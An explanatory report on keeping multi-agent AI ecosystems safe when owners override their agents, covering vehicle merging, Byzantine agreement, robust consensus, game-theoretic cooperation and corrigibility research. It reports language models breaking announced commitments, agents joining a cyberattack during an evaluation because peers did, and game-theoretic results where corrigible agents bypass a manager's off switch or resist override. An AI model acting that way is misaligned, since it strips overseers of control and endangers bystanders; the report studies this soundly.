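# Designing AI agent ecosystems that stay safe when individual principals override their agents

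## What an override is and how it breaks cooperation

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) finds this loop in self-driving cars and chess engines as well as in agents built on language models. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. Agents with different principals form an agent ecosystem when they share a resource or a space and affect one another. They usually avoid interfering with one another by following a protocol, a set of shared rules for announcing intentions, dividing resources or avoiding collisions.

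The protocol matters most when the agents answer to different principals. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of two engineers whose coding agents both start rewriting the login code in one repository. A principal who owns every agent can settle any dispute between them, but neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Unless the engineers have agreed on an arbiter beforehand, nobody can settle the dispute, and safety depends on each side following the rules.

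### A broken promise on the motorway

Suppose an automated car needs to change lanes, and another automated car, slightly behind it in the target lane, announces that it will open a gap. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, simulated a working version of this exchange. The merging car sends a request every 100 milliseconds until the yielding car accepts, and then sends a confirmation. Both cars keep exchanging messages at that rate during the manoeuvre. The yielding car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its lower speed. This opens about 9 m in five seconds relative to traffic that keeps a constant speed, and the merging car moves over once the gap is large enough.

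Now the yielding car's owner presses the accelerator while the merging car is halfway across the lane marking. At 2 m/s², the yielding car closes the extra 9 m in about four seconds.

The owner is the principal, and the driving software is the agent. Pressing the accelerator is an override, which is when a principal takes control from an agent or orders it to act against the protocol. Closing the promised gap is a defection, which means any breach of the protocol, whatever the motive. The merging car, which still follows the protocol after the other has defected, is the compliant agent. An override and a defection can each happen without the other. An owner who takes the wheel but leaves the gap open has overridden the agent without defecting, and software can defect without being overridden.

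### Four forms of override

The simplest override is taking manual control. The software stops driving, but its radio may keep transmitting. In the protocol of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the merging car abandons the manoeuvre as soon as it receives any message from the yielding car other than an acceptance or a report that the manoeuvre is under way. Software that detects the owner pressing the pedal can therefore warn the merging car within about a tenth of a second. But if the software keeps broadcasting "under way" while the owner accelerates, the merging car goes on acting on false information.

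An owner can also leave the agent in charge but order it to break a promise, for example by saying "don't let that one in." The agent's promise to one party then conflicts with an instruction from another. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that only the party who received a promise, or someone authorised by that party or by the operator's policy, can release the agent from it, regardless of rank. On this view, the owner on the motorway can make the car break its promise but cannot cancel it, and the merging car keeps its claim to the gap.

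Language models do not reliably apply that rule on their own. Wei and colleagues simulated an office chat in which an assistant promised something to one employee and someone else then cancelled it. With no stated policy, the model gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague cancelled it directly and in 100% when the manager did. When given a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel, it consulted the employee instead. The study was set in a single company, where a manager arguably has some say (the researchers treat the manager's case as open when no policy exists), whereas a car owner has much less claim to speak for a stranger in the next lane.

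An override is harder to spot when it is a change to the agent's settings. An owner who selects a more assertive driving style may not know that the car has an outstanding commitment. The car breaks that commitment later, when the new setting conflicts with it. A haulage firm that changes the setting for its whole fleet overrides every lorry at once.

Finally, the owner may withdraw the agent by switching off the cooperation feature or taking the next exit. The other agents then stop receiving its messages, just as they would if its radio had failed. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' design, a merging car that stops receiving messages stays in the manoeuvre until a timer runs out, which can be eight seconds after the first request. Until then, it has to rely on its own check that the gap is safe.

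### What an override is not

From the next lane, an override can look like other failures. The yielding car might have a fault, or its agent might have promised something it could never do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about the second case.

The model there promises something its deployment gives it no way to do, so the promise can fail without any principal intervening. An outsider might also have hijacked the car or forged its messages. Digital signatures help against forgery because they let a receiver check that a message comes from a legitimate vehicle, but they don't help against an override, because the owner's car is a legitimate vehicle with valid credentials.

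The agent may also have defected for reasons of its own. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine language models announced a move in simple games and then chose one in private. They departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, although no human told them to. Economists use the term "agency loss" when an agent doesn't fully do what its principal wanted, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to AI agents that pursue hidden goals. In an override, by contrast, the agent does what its principal wants but fails everybody else.

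Aligning each agent better with its own principal therefore does not solve the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that well-aligned agents will still come into conflict if their principals' interests diverge. A perfectly obedient car closes the gap as soon as its owner tells it to. Overrides have also received less attention than related problems. Reid and colleagues' long catalogue of multi-agent failures, for example, explicitly excludes those in which a human principal breaks the agreed governance.

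### Why a broken promise can be worse than none

A car that offers a gap and then closes it does more damage than one that never offers a gap, because the merging car has already changed its speed and position to take the gap. Without the offer, the merging car would only have had to wait or pick another opening.

Simulations show the harm that misplaced reliance can do. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) compares merging strategies that make different assumptions about the car behind. When that car did not cooperate, the strategy that assumed it would took longer to merge and ran into a conflict with it at the merge point. Assuming an uncooperative car had no disadvantage even when the other car was cooperative, because the merging car sped up and took the gap ahead. This second result somewhat overstates the case for assuming the worst, since the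 researchers designed the scenario to provoke conflict. The cars also exchanged no promises. An explicit promise gives the merging car more reason to rely on the other, and so more to lose if the other breaks it.

Something similar happens in a platoon, a line of vehicles that exchange data and coordinate speed so they can follow one another closely. In *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025), the first followers in one lane braked to a stop at 6 m/s². A messaging scheme that accounted only for braking started by platoon leaders led to crashes in both light and heavy traffic. A scheme that also accounted for braking by followers kept the cars at least about 3 m apart; the target was 5 m. The vehicles behind had relied on an expectation that was no longer true, even though no vehicle had sent false data.

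Sensors are only a partial remedy. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) observes that a car can check a message about the present against its cameras and radar, but a negotiated manoeuvre concerns the future, which the car can only extrapolate from current measurements. Its sensors may therefore detect nothing wrong until the car that agreed to yield speeds up.

### The arithmetic of close following

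How dangerous a defection is depends heavily on how much room the protocol had allowed the cars to give up. Take a car following another in the same lane. If the car in front brakes to a stop, the follower travels on for the length of its delay and then brakes too. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the follower's speed, b its braking and t its delay, while u and B are the speed and braking of the car in front. This is a simplified form of the safe-distance rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), with the follower holding its speed during the delay. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and leave d = v·t, speed times delay.

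At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a following vehicle that receives a radio message about the braking after 0.1 s needs a gap of 2.5 m. Without messages, it has to detect the braking itself, and assuming that takes 1 s, it needs 25 m. A 15 m gap is therefore ample with messages but far too short without them.

These numbers are realistic. Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2011), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, fitted cars with radio links that let them follow at time gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 s, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 s for ordinary adaptive cruise control. At 25 m/s, a 0.6 s gap is 15 m. The assumed delay of 1 s is slightly less than the roughly 1.1 s that a commercial cruise control took to react in a road test cited in *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020). The 0.1 s delay is more idealised, because it covers the message but not the time the brakes take to take effect.

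The assumption of equal braking and equal speed also carries a lot of weight, as a few variations show.

| Follower's speed | Front car's speed | Braking, follower / front car | Delay | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | equal | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | equal | 1 s | 25 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 6 / 8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 15.5 m |
| 27 m/s | 25 m/s | 6 / 6 m/s² | 0.1 s | 11.4 m |
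| 27 m/s | 25 m/s | 6 / 6 m/s² | 1 s | 35.7 m |

A follower with weaker brakes than the car in front is slightly too close at 15 m, even with fast messages. The last two rows resemble the merging example, in which an owner approaches from behind at a higher speed.

An override can create danger here before either car brakes. If the owner of the front car switches off its radio, the follower's delay rises from 0.1 s to 1 s and the gap it needs rises from 2.5 m to 25 m, while the actual gap is still 15 m. If the follower drops back as gently as the yielding car did in the merging example, it takes five and a half seconds to gain the missing 10 m. The danger is greatest at the start, and the follower will hit the front car if that car makes an emergency stop just after its radio goes off. After one second of gentle braking, the follower is moving at 23 m/s and is 16 m behind. If both cars can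 brake at 6 m/s², it then needs only 15 m, so it can just stop in time, provided it keeps to the lower speed until the gap has grown.

### Losing safety and losing efficiency

Once the follower has dropped back to 25 m, it no longer depends on the other car's messages. It has entered a fallback mode, which stays safe without relying on the promises of others but is usually less efficient. If every car is 5 m long and drives at 25 m/s, a lane carries 4,500 cars an hour with 15 m gaps and 3,000 with 25 m gaps, a third fewer.

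An override can reduce efficiency or safety, depending on when it comes, and the two losses call for different responses. If the owner accelerates before the merging car has begun to move over, the merging car stays in its lane and loses a few seconds. If the merging car is already halfway across the lane marking, the same acceleration can cause a crash. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues measured the loss of efficiency. Letting the merging car cancel an unwanted manoeuvre halved the average time that cars spent in failed attempts, and it raised the number of successful attempts by 5 to 7% at most of the traffic densities they tested.

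An agent ecosystem is only useful if its agents rely on each other to some extent, so designers can't avoid the danger by having agents trust no one. Driving has the same constraint. Under the full safe-distance rule, a car that allows for unlimited braking by the car in front must treat that car as if it were already standing still, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that this would prevent normal traffic flow.

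### Why designers cannot simply ban overrides

The owner may have good reason to press the accelerator after the car has promised a gap. A lorry may be about to hit the car from behind, or the software may have misjudged the road. Locking the accelerator to keep the promise would block these overrides too. Companies that test self-driving cars put a safety driver in the seat to stop unsafe decisions, and count a "disengagement" each time the driver does so.

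People also override software agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it work for long periods without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Qian and colleagues require that humans be able to override agents at every level of their protocol, even though the protocol exists to keep agents to declared intentions. Theorists of corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction, shutdown or override from those entitled to impose them, also want to protect this power, and some laws require it.

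*An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (Altché, Qian and de La Fortelle, 2017) proposes a narrower limit, a supervising program that overrules human drivers only when a collision or deadlock is imminent. In simulation, the program ran in real time for up to a dozen vehicles. It would stop the owner in the merging example if every owner had accepted a supervisor with power over their car. Independent principals often have no such supervisor, and one that assessed the situation wrongly would block human correction just when it was needed.

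The merging car cannot tell in time whether the owner of the car behind it is correcting a fault or jumping the queue, so it must stay safe in either case. This raises two questions about any ecosystem whose principals can override their agents. The first is how one defection affects the agents that still comply and the people who depend on them. The second is what those agents then owe the defector and each other, and what they need from the surrounding system to stay safe.

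## What theory says about groups with defecting members

The merging car has to stay safe without knowing why the other car broke its promise. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since about 1980. In a Byzantine fault, a member of a group may behave arbitrarily, including telling different members different things. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a broken chip, a hijacked machine and an overridden agent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave the fault its name, mentions "a perfectly good processor being operated by a human" who wants to disrupt the system.

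Some theoretical results give the number of defectors a group can tolerate. Game theorists have studied what keeps members cooperating, and in a few recent papers, researchers examine whether agents that accept correction individually still accept it in a group.

### Why three members cannot agree if one lies

Lamport and colleagues imagine generals camped around an enemy city who must all attack or all retreat and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. The problem is to find a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

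With three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, no procedure works. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats. Further messages don't help if the traitor lies consistently.

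Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one and refer them to the rigorous proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Lamport later recalled that, before that proof, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

For larger groups, the rule is that n members can tolerate f Byzantine members only if

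n ≥ 3f + 1

The proof builds on the result that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If six generals had a procedure that coped with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six. A single traitor among the three would then control two parts, which the procedure can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. This contradicts the earlier result, so no such procedure for six can exist. The same argument works for any group of 3f or fewer generals with f traitors.

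Settling for rough agreement doesn't lower the threshold. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem is just as hard if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. Vehicles that negotiate speeds and gaps therefore can't withstand a larger share of defectors just because their numbers only need to match approximately.

### What a fourth member and signatures change

Four generals can cope with one traitor by relaying the orders they receive. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same three orders, find no majority,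 and follow a default set beforehand, which in the story is to retreat.

Each additional traitor requires another round of relaying, so f traitors require f + 1 rounds. The number of messages grows much faster. With ten members and three traitors, the last round alone can require 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. Even if the radio could carry them all, the merging cars send every 100 milliseconds, so four rounds would take 0.4 seconds. A car at 25 m/s travels 10 m in that time.

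Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a commander who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other leaves evidence of treachery. The lieutenants exchange the orders, see that the commander signed both, and reach the same decision by applying the same rule to the pair. Three generals can therefore cope with one traitor. Signed messages let the loyal members agree on what one sender announced however many traitors there are. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives a higher minimum for signed messages, 2f + 1 members for f traitors. A group also needs that many members to decide by majority vote, because the loyal members must outnumber the traitors.

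| Defectors | Members needed, unsigned messages | Members needed, signed messages and a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

Signatures expose a member that sends conflicting messages to different members. But an overridden car usually sends everyone the same promise and breaks it later. Its signature can help others assign blame afterwards but can't make the car keep the promise.

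Members can detect a missing message only if they know how long a message may take and their clocks roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without synchronised clocks or something equivalent, no procedure works, even against traitors who only fail to send messages. An owner who switches off the cooperation feature is this kind of traitor. If messages are unsigned, the group must count failed radio links as well as failed members towards f.

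### Averaging without the outliers

In many protocols, the members have to agree on a number, such as a common speed or each member's share of a budget. A simple method is for every member to repeatedly average its value with its neighbours' values until all the values match. But a single member that announces the same value in every round eventually pulls all the others to that value.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule that prevents this. It assumes that at most F members misbehave. In every round, each member does the following:

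1. It lists the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the F highest of those that are above its own value. If fewer than F are above its own, it discards all of them.
3. It does the same with the F lowest of those below its own value.
4. It averages what is left with its own value, and announces the result in the next round.

Suppose five members all hear one another, F is 1, and their values are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100. The member at 100 is the defector and never moves. With equal weights, the first round goes like this:

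| Member's value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

In the next round the lowest member moves to 11.875 while the others stay at 12, and its distance from 12 shrinks to a quarter of its previous size each round. Under plain averaging, all four would have jumped to 29.2 in the first round and kept climbing towards 100. A drawback of the filter is that three members also discarded the honest value of 10. A subtler defector that kept announcing 12.9, for example, could still influence the result, but it couldn't push the result outside the range of the honest members' starting values.

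That limit on the range holds whatever the shape of the network, as long as no more than F members misbehave. Whether the honest members ever agree does depend on who hears whom. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that they always will if and only if the network is what they call (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For F = 1, this means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one of these must be true:

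- every member of one of the groups hears from at least two members outside its own group; or
- the two groups together contain at least two members who do.

For larger F, F + 1 replaces "two" wherever "two" counts members. The purpose is to ensure that enough members hear more outside values than they can discard.

A network can have many links and still fail the test. Suppose there are two fleets of four lorries, each lorry hears the other three in its fleet and two from the other fleet, and F is 2. One fleet starts with a following gap of 20 m and the other with 30 m. Each lorry treats the two values from the other fleet as extreme and discards them, so the fleets never agree, even though no lorry has defected. LeBlanc and colleagues use the same network to make this point, though their example does not involve lorries. The result is a concern for ecosystems with several principals, because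 members that share a principal may well start from similar values and talk mostly to one another.

The theorem covers defectors that send everyone the same value, as a radio broadcast does. Separate conditions apply to defectors that can send different values to different neighbours. In a group where everyone hears every broadcast, 2F + 1 members are enough to satisfy the theorem's condition, the same number as in the table for signed messages with a majority vote. Broadcasting, like signing, helps because it makes it hard for a defector to tell different members different things.

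Lamport and colleagues' warning about informal reasoning also applied here. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) provided the first machine-checked version of the result, and the process exposed imprecise wording in the main theorem and several gaps in its proof.

### Where the assumptions break down

All of these results require the number of defectors to stay within a limit, and the group is more likely to exceed it when overrides come in clusters. Suppose ten agents run a protocol that tolerates three defectors, and each principal overrides on 5% of occasions. If the principals decide independently, four or more override together about once in 1,000 occasions. Now suppose that on one occasion in twenty, a traffic warning reaches every principal and raises each one's chance of overriding to 50%, and that the chance is about 2.6% otherwise. Each principal still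 overrides 5% of the time, but the group now exceeds its limit on about 4% of occasions, roughly forty times as often.

These percentages are only illustrative, but exceeding the limit has severe effects. If a second member in the averaging example also announces 100 while F is still 1, each honest member discards one 100 and keeps the other. After one round the honest values are 29.2, 34, 34 and 34.

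Designers should count principals as well as agents. A haulage firm that runs four of the ten lorries can exceed a limit of three defecting agents with one change to its settings. A software supplier can do the same with an update that changes the behaviour of every customer's agent.

There is some evidence that misbehaviour clusters among AI agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face during an evaluation. One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing it. Anderson argues that a shared environment can set off the same misbehaviour in many agents at once. No principals ordered the attack, so the incident isn't evidence of how often human overrides cluster, but it does undermine the assumption that agents fail independently.

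The thresholds also assume that every loyal member carries out the procedure correctly, and language models often don't. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) studies groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, that had to agree on a number but had no stake in its value. Larger groups agreed less often even when every agent was honest, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports failures well within the range n ≥ 3f + 1, where a working procedure provably exists.

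The theorem still holds, but an agent that garbles a message it should have passed on counts as another faulty member, so a group may reach the number of faults it can tolerate before any principal intervenes. One response is to adapt the filter to language models. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent judges how far to trust its neighbours' answers, filters them and then refines its own. Where the protocol only concerns numbers or fixed commands, it seems safer to let ordinary code relay, sort and vote, and have the model supply only its own proposal.

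The most serious limitation for vehicles is that agreeing on a value doesn't prevent a collision. Lamport and colleagues state that their solutions can only make all processors use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. Every car may agree that the yielding car has promised a gap, and the gap may still close. The agreed number may also be unsafe. If four cars propose following gaps of 10, 11, 12 and 13 m, the filter brings them to about 12 m, less than half the 25 m that a car at 25 m/s needs once it has lost its messages. Staying within the honest members' range guarantees a safe value only if every value in that range is safe. Discarding a defector's number also leaves its car in the next lane, where it can still cause a collision.

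### What keeps members cooperating

The threshold results take the number of defectors as given. Game theorists study why anyone follows a protocol when they could gain by breaking it. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T = 5 and the cooperator receives S = 0.

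In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Repetition can change that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It reflects both patience and the chance that the two will meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and defects for ever after. Then cooperating throughout is worth

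R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

while defecting now earns T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Two coding agents that will share a repository for months can easily have a δ above that. Two cars that meet once on a motorway have a δ close to zero, so the threat of future retaliation gives neither owner a reason to keep a promise. Members can raise δ by sharing records of who defected, so that both the victim and the defector's future partners respond.

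An override changes this calculation because the principal makes the choice and may value the outcomes differently from the agent. An owner who is late for a flight may value the lone defector's payoff at 20, which raises the threshold to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. The owner may also not know that the two agents have a long-standing relationship to lose.

### How one override becomes a feud

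Permanent retaliation would end a partnership at the first override, including one that prevented an accident. Under tit-for-tat, which is milder, an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Sustaining cooperation this way requires slightly more patient players, because a player can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to cooperation. That player gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, and so doesn't benefit as long as δ is at least 2/3.

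Between two agents that both follow tit-for-tat, a single override never stops echoing. Here A's owner forces a defection in round 2 and then hands control back:

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (override) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

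Because each agent copies the other's last move, the two keep taking turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. A second override can lower it further. If an owner forces an agent to defect when it would have cooperated and the other is already defecting, both defect and keep copying each other's defection, earning 1 each per round. These overrides only turn cooperation into defection, so the pair cannot return to cooperation.

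Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes letting a defection pass. After the other player defects, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g and cooperates anyway with probability g. The forgiveness rate g can't be too high, or defecting becomes profitable. For very patient players there are two limits:

- A player that defects once gains 2 and risks losing 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. Deterring this requires 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3.
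- A player that always defects receives 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. Keeping this at or below 3 requires g to be at most 1/2.

The stricter limit applies, so the highest safe forgiveness rate is 1/3. For less patient players the rate is lower, about 0.26 when δ is 0.9. If both agents forgive at a rate of 1/3, an override leads to two acts of retaliation on average, and to five or more in about 13% of cases.

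An overridden agent may know that its own side defected first, so it can end the feud by accepting the first retaliation without answering it, rather than relying on chance to end it. This only works if the agent regains control and can tell that its principal caused the defection. It may not be able to tell if the principal changed a setting.

### When retaliation injures bystanders

The model's payoffs cover only the two players. On a road, an agent that retaliates by closing a gap when another car has closed one endangers its own passengers and the drivers behind. It may also endanger passengers in the defecting car who had no part in the override. Forgiveness reduces the number of such acts but doesn't make any of them acceptable, and an average of two dangerous manoeuvres after every override would be a terrible safety record.

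Retaliation is also hard to direct at one member of a larger group. A member that punishes a greedy neighbour by taking more from a shared pool leaves less for everybody. Other members that follow tit-for-tat may mistake the punishment for a new defection and take more themselves, which can exhaust the pool. Researchers have measured this kind of collapse in groups of language-model agents.

Conditional cooperation is therefore best limited to favours. A compliant agent can refuse to open gaps for a known defector, or give its requests lower priority, while still keeping a safe distance from it. This penalty delays the defector without putting anyone at risk. It requires the group to identify the defector correctly, which depends on safeguards in the shared system.

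Even a harmless penalty can weaken a principal's control over its agent while protecting the group. If every override reduces the cooperation an agent later receives, an agent built to maximise its long-run payoff has a reason to prevent its principal from overriding it.

### Corrigible agents in a group

Researchers usually study that control with the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it should act. It doesn't know how much the human values the action. If the human always stops harmful actions and allows the rest, waiting is never worse than acting. An agent is corrigible in this game if it prefers waiting or is indifferent.

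Real humans make mistakes, which gives a confident agent a reason not to wait. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) work out the exact limit in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratically the human chooses. The agent waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is certain enough to act or switch itself off without asking.

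Stronger guarantees exist for single agents. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's goals so that deference and preserving access to the off switch always outweigh doing the task. It proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the agent can observe only part of the situation. Agrawal and colleagues find that corrigibility often no longer holds when several agents play together.

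In their example, agents A and B each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times A's plus 0.6 times B's. An agent can launch its campaign, bypassing the manager's switch, or it can wait for the manager or scrap the campaign. The payoffs each agent expects are as follows, with A's first:

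| | B launches | B waits | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If B scraps its campaign, A prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same holds for B. But if both are waiting, A can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once A launches, B can raise its own expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch and the manager controls neither. Both agents then expect a lower payoff than if both had waited.

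The agents bypass the manager because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent thinks would be a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues show that when another agent acts, an agent will wait only if its own marginal contribution passes the single-agent test. Here, if B launches, A's campaign changes the outcome by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The variance of that change is 0.32, which sets the limit for waiting at 0.16. A expects the change to be worth 0.384, so it is far too confident to wait.

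The researchers say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' values, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the very slight single-agent preference in this example, 0.49 against 0.48. The exception is when the joint value is just the sum of the separate values. In that case, a group is corrigible exactly when every member is. Adding even a small constant to that sum can break the result. An agent with μ = 0.4 is corrigible alone, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its marginal contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops waiting once the other acts. Agents that share a space seldom have values that add up. For example, two cars that both move into one gap achieve much less than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

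Supervision by a more competent human doesn't always help either. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) modelled two agents that can each choose a move or ask a human to choose. When each agent had a best move regardless of what the other did, both became more willing to ask as the human became more rational. When the agents thought their interests might conflict, they became less willing to ask, under some conditions, as the human's judgement improved. The researchers also found conditions under which both agents still ask.

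They then looked at an agent defending against an adversary, with a human who could see the adversary's move. If the human was fully rational and shared the defender's goals, the defender asked the human whenever it had any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If the human chose at random, the defender was at best indifferent to asking, and if the human worked against its goals, it never asked. An agent designed this way accepts oversight only while it trusts its overseer. This is a weak basis for oversight, which matters most when the agent's judgement is wrong.

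In the main model of Agrawal and colleagues, both agents answer to one human, move at the same time and can't communicate. The researchers expect several principals to make matters worse, but leave that case to future work. An earlier version of their paper gives an informal example of that case, where two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side receives a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each receives 3. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the one that waited receives 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, because neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

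Which outcome they reach depends on how much each system trusts the other to wait. If q is the probability that the other system waits, waiting is worth 2 + 4q and acting is worth 3 + q, so a system should wait when q is at least 1/3. A credible promise to wait can keep q above that level, but q can fall below it if a government is known for overriding its system's promises. The other side's system then has a reason to act before its own government has decided anything.

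A designer who controls a whole family of agents has more options. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to make a goal corrigible without loss of performance, and to extend corrigibility to any new agents that a corrigible agent creates. The method doesn't cover agents that somebody else built, which are most of the agents that a compliant agent will meet in an ecosystem with many principals.

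## Experiments on how people direct and override their agents

How often a group exceeds its limit on defectors depends on what principals tell their agents to do. These instructions are assumptions in theoretical models, but behavioural economists study them by paying people to play simple games, either directly or through software that plays for them. People cooperated more through an agent in some experiments and cheated more in others. Few experiments let a principal take back control while the agent was playing, so most evidence on overrides is indirect.

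### Deciding before the journey starts

*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) summarises experiments on automated vehicles that Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran with 1,225 volunteers. The volunteers faced a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if they all do. They could run a vehicle's air conditioner for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. People who programmed the vehicle beforehand cooperated more than people who dealt with the others directly. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, this difference did not depend on the volunteers' social values.

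Follow-up experiments suggested that programmers paid less attention to short-term rewards. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* gives the example of a driver who is hot at a stoplight and turns on the air conditioner by reflex, whereas someone planning ahead is more likely to consider the trade-off. The same researchers found a similar effect in bargaining. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which people negotiated or played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants made fairer decisions when they acted through an agent.

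Fairness may depend less on using an agent than on deciding in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) notes that de Melo's group also found more fairness when participants stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, without programming anything.

If the benefit comes from planning, an override halfway through could undo it. In one of the vehicle experiments, participants could change their minds at any time, and Pacific Standard reports that those who programmed their vehicles still cooperated more. The result is encouraging, but leaving an air conditioner off is a mild sacrifice, and nobody's safety depended on the choice.

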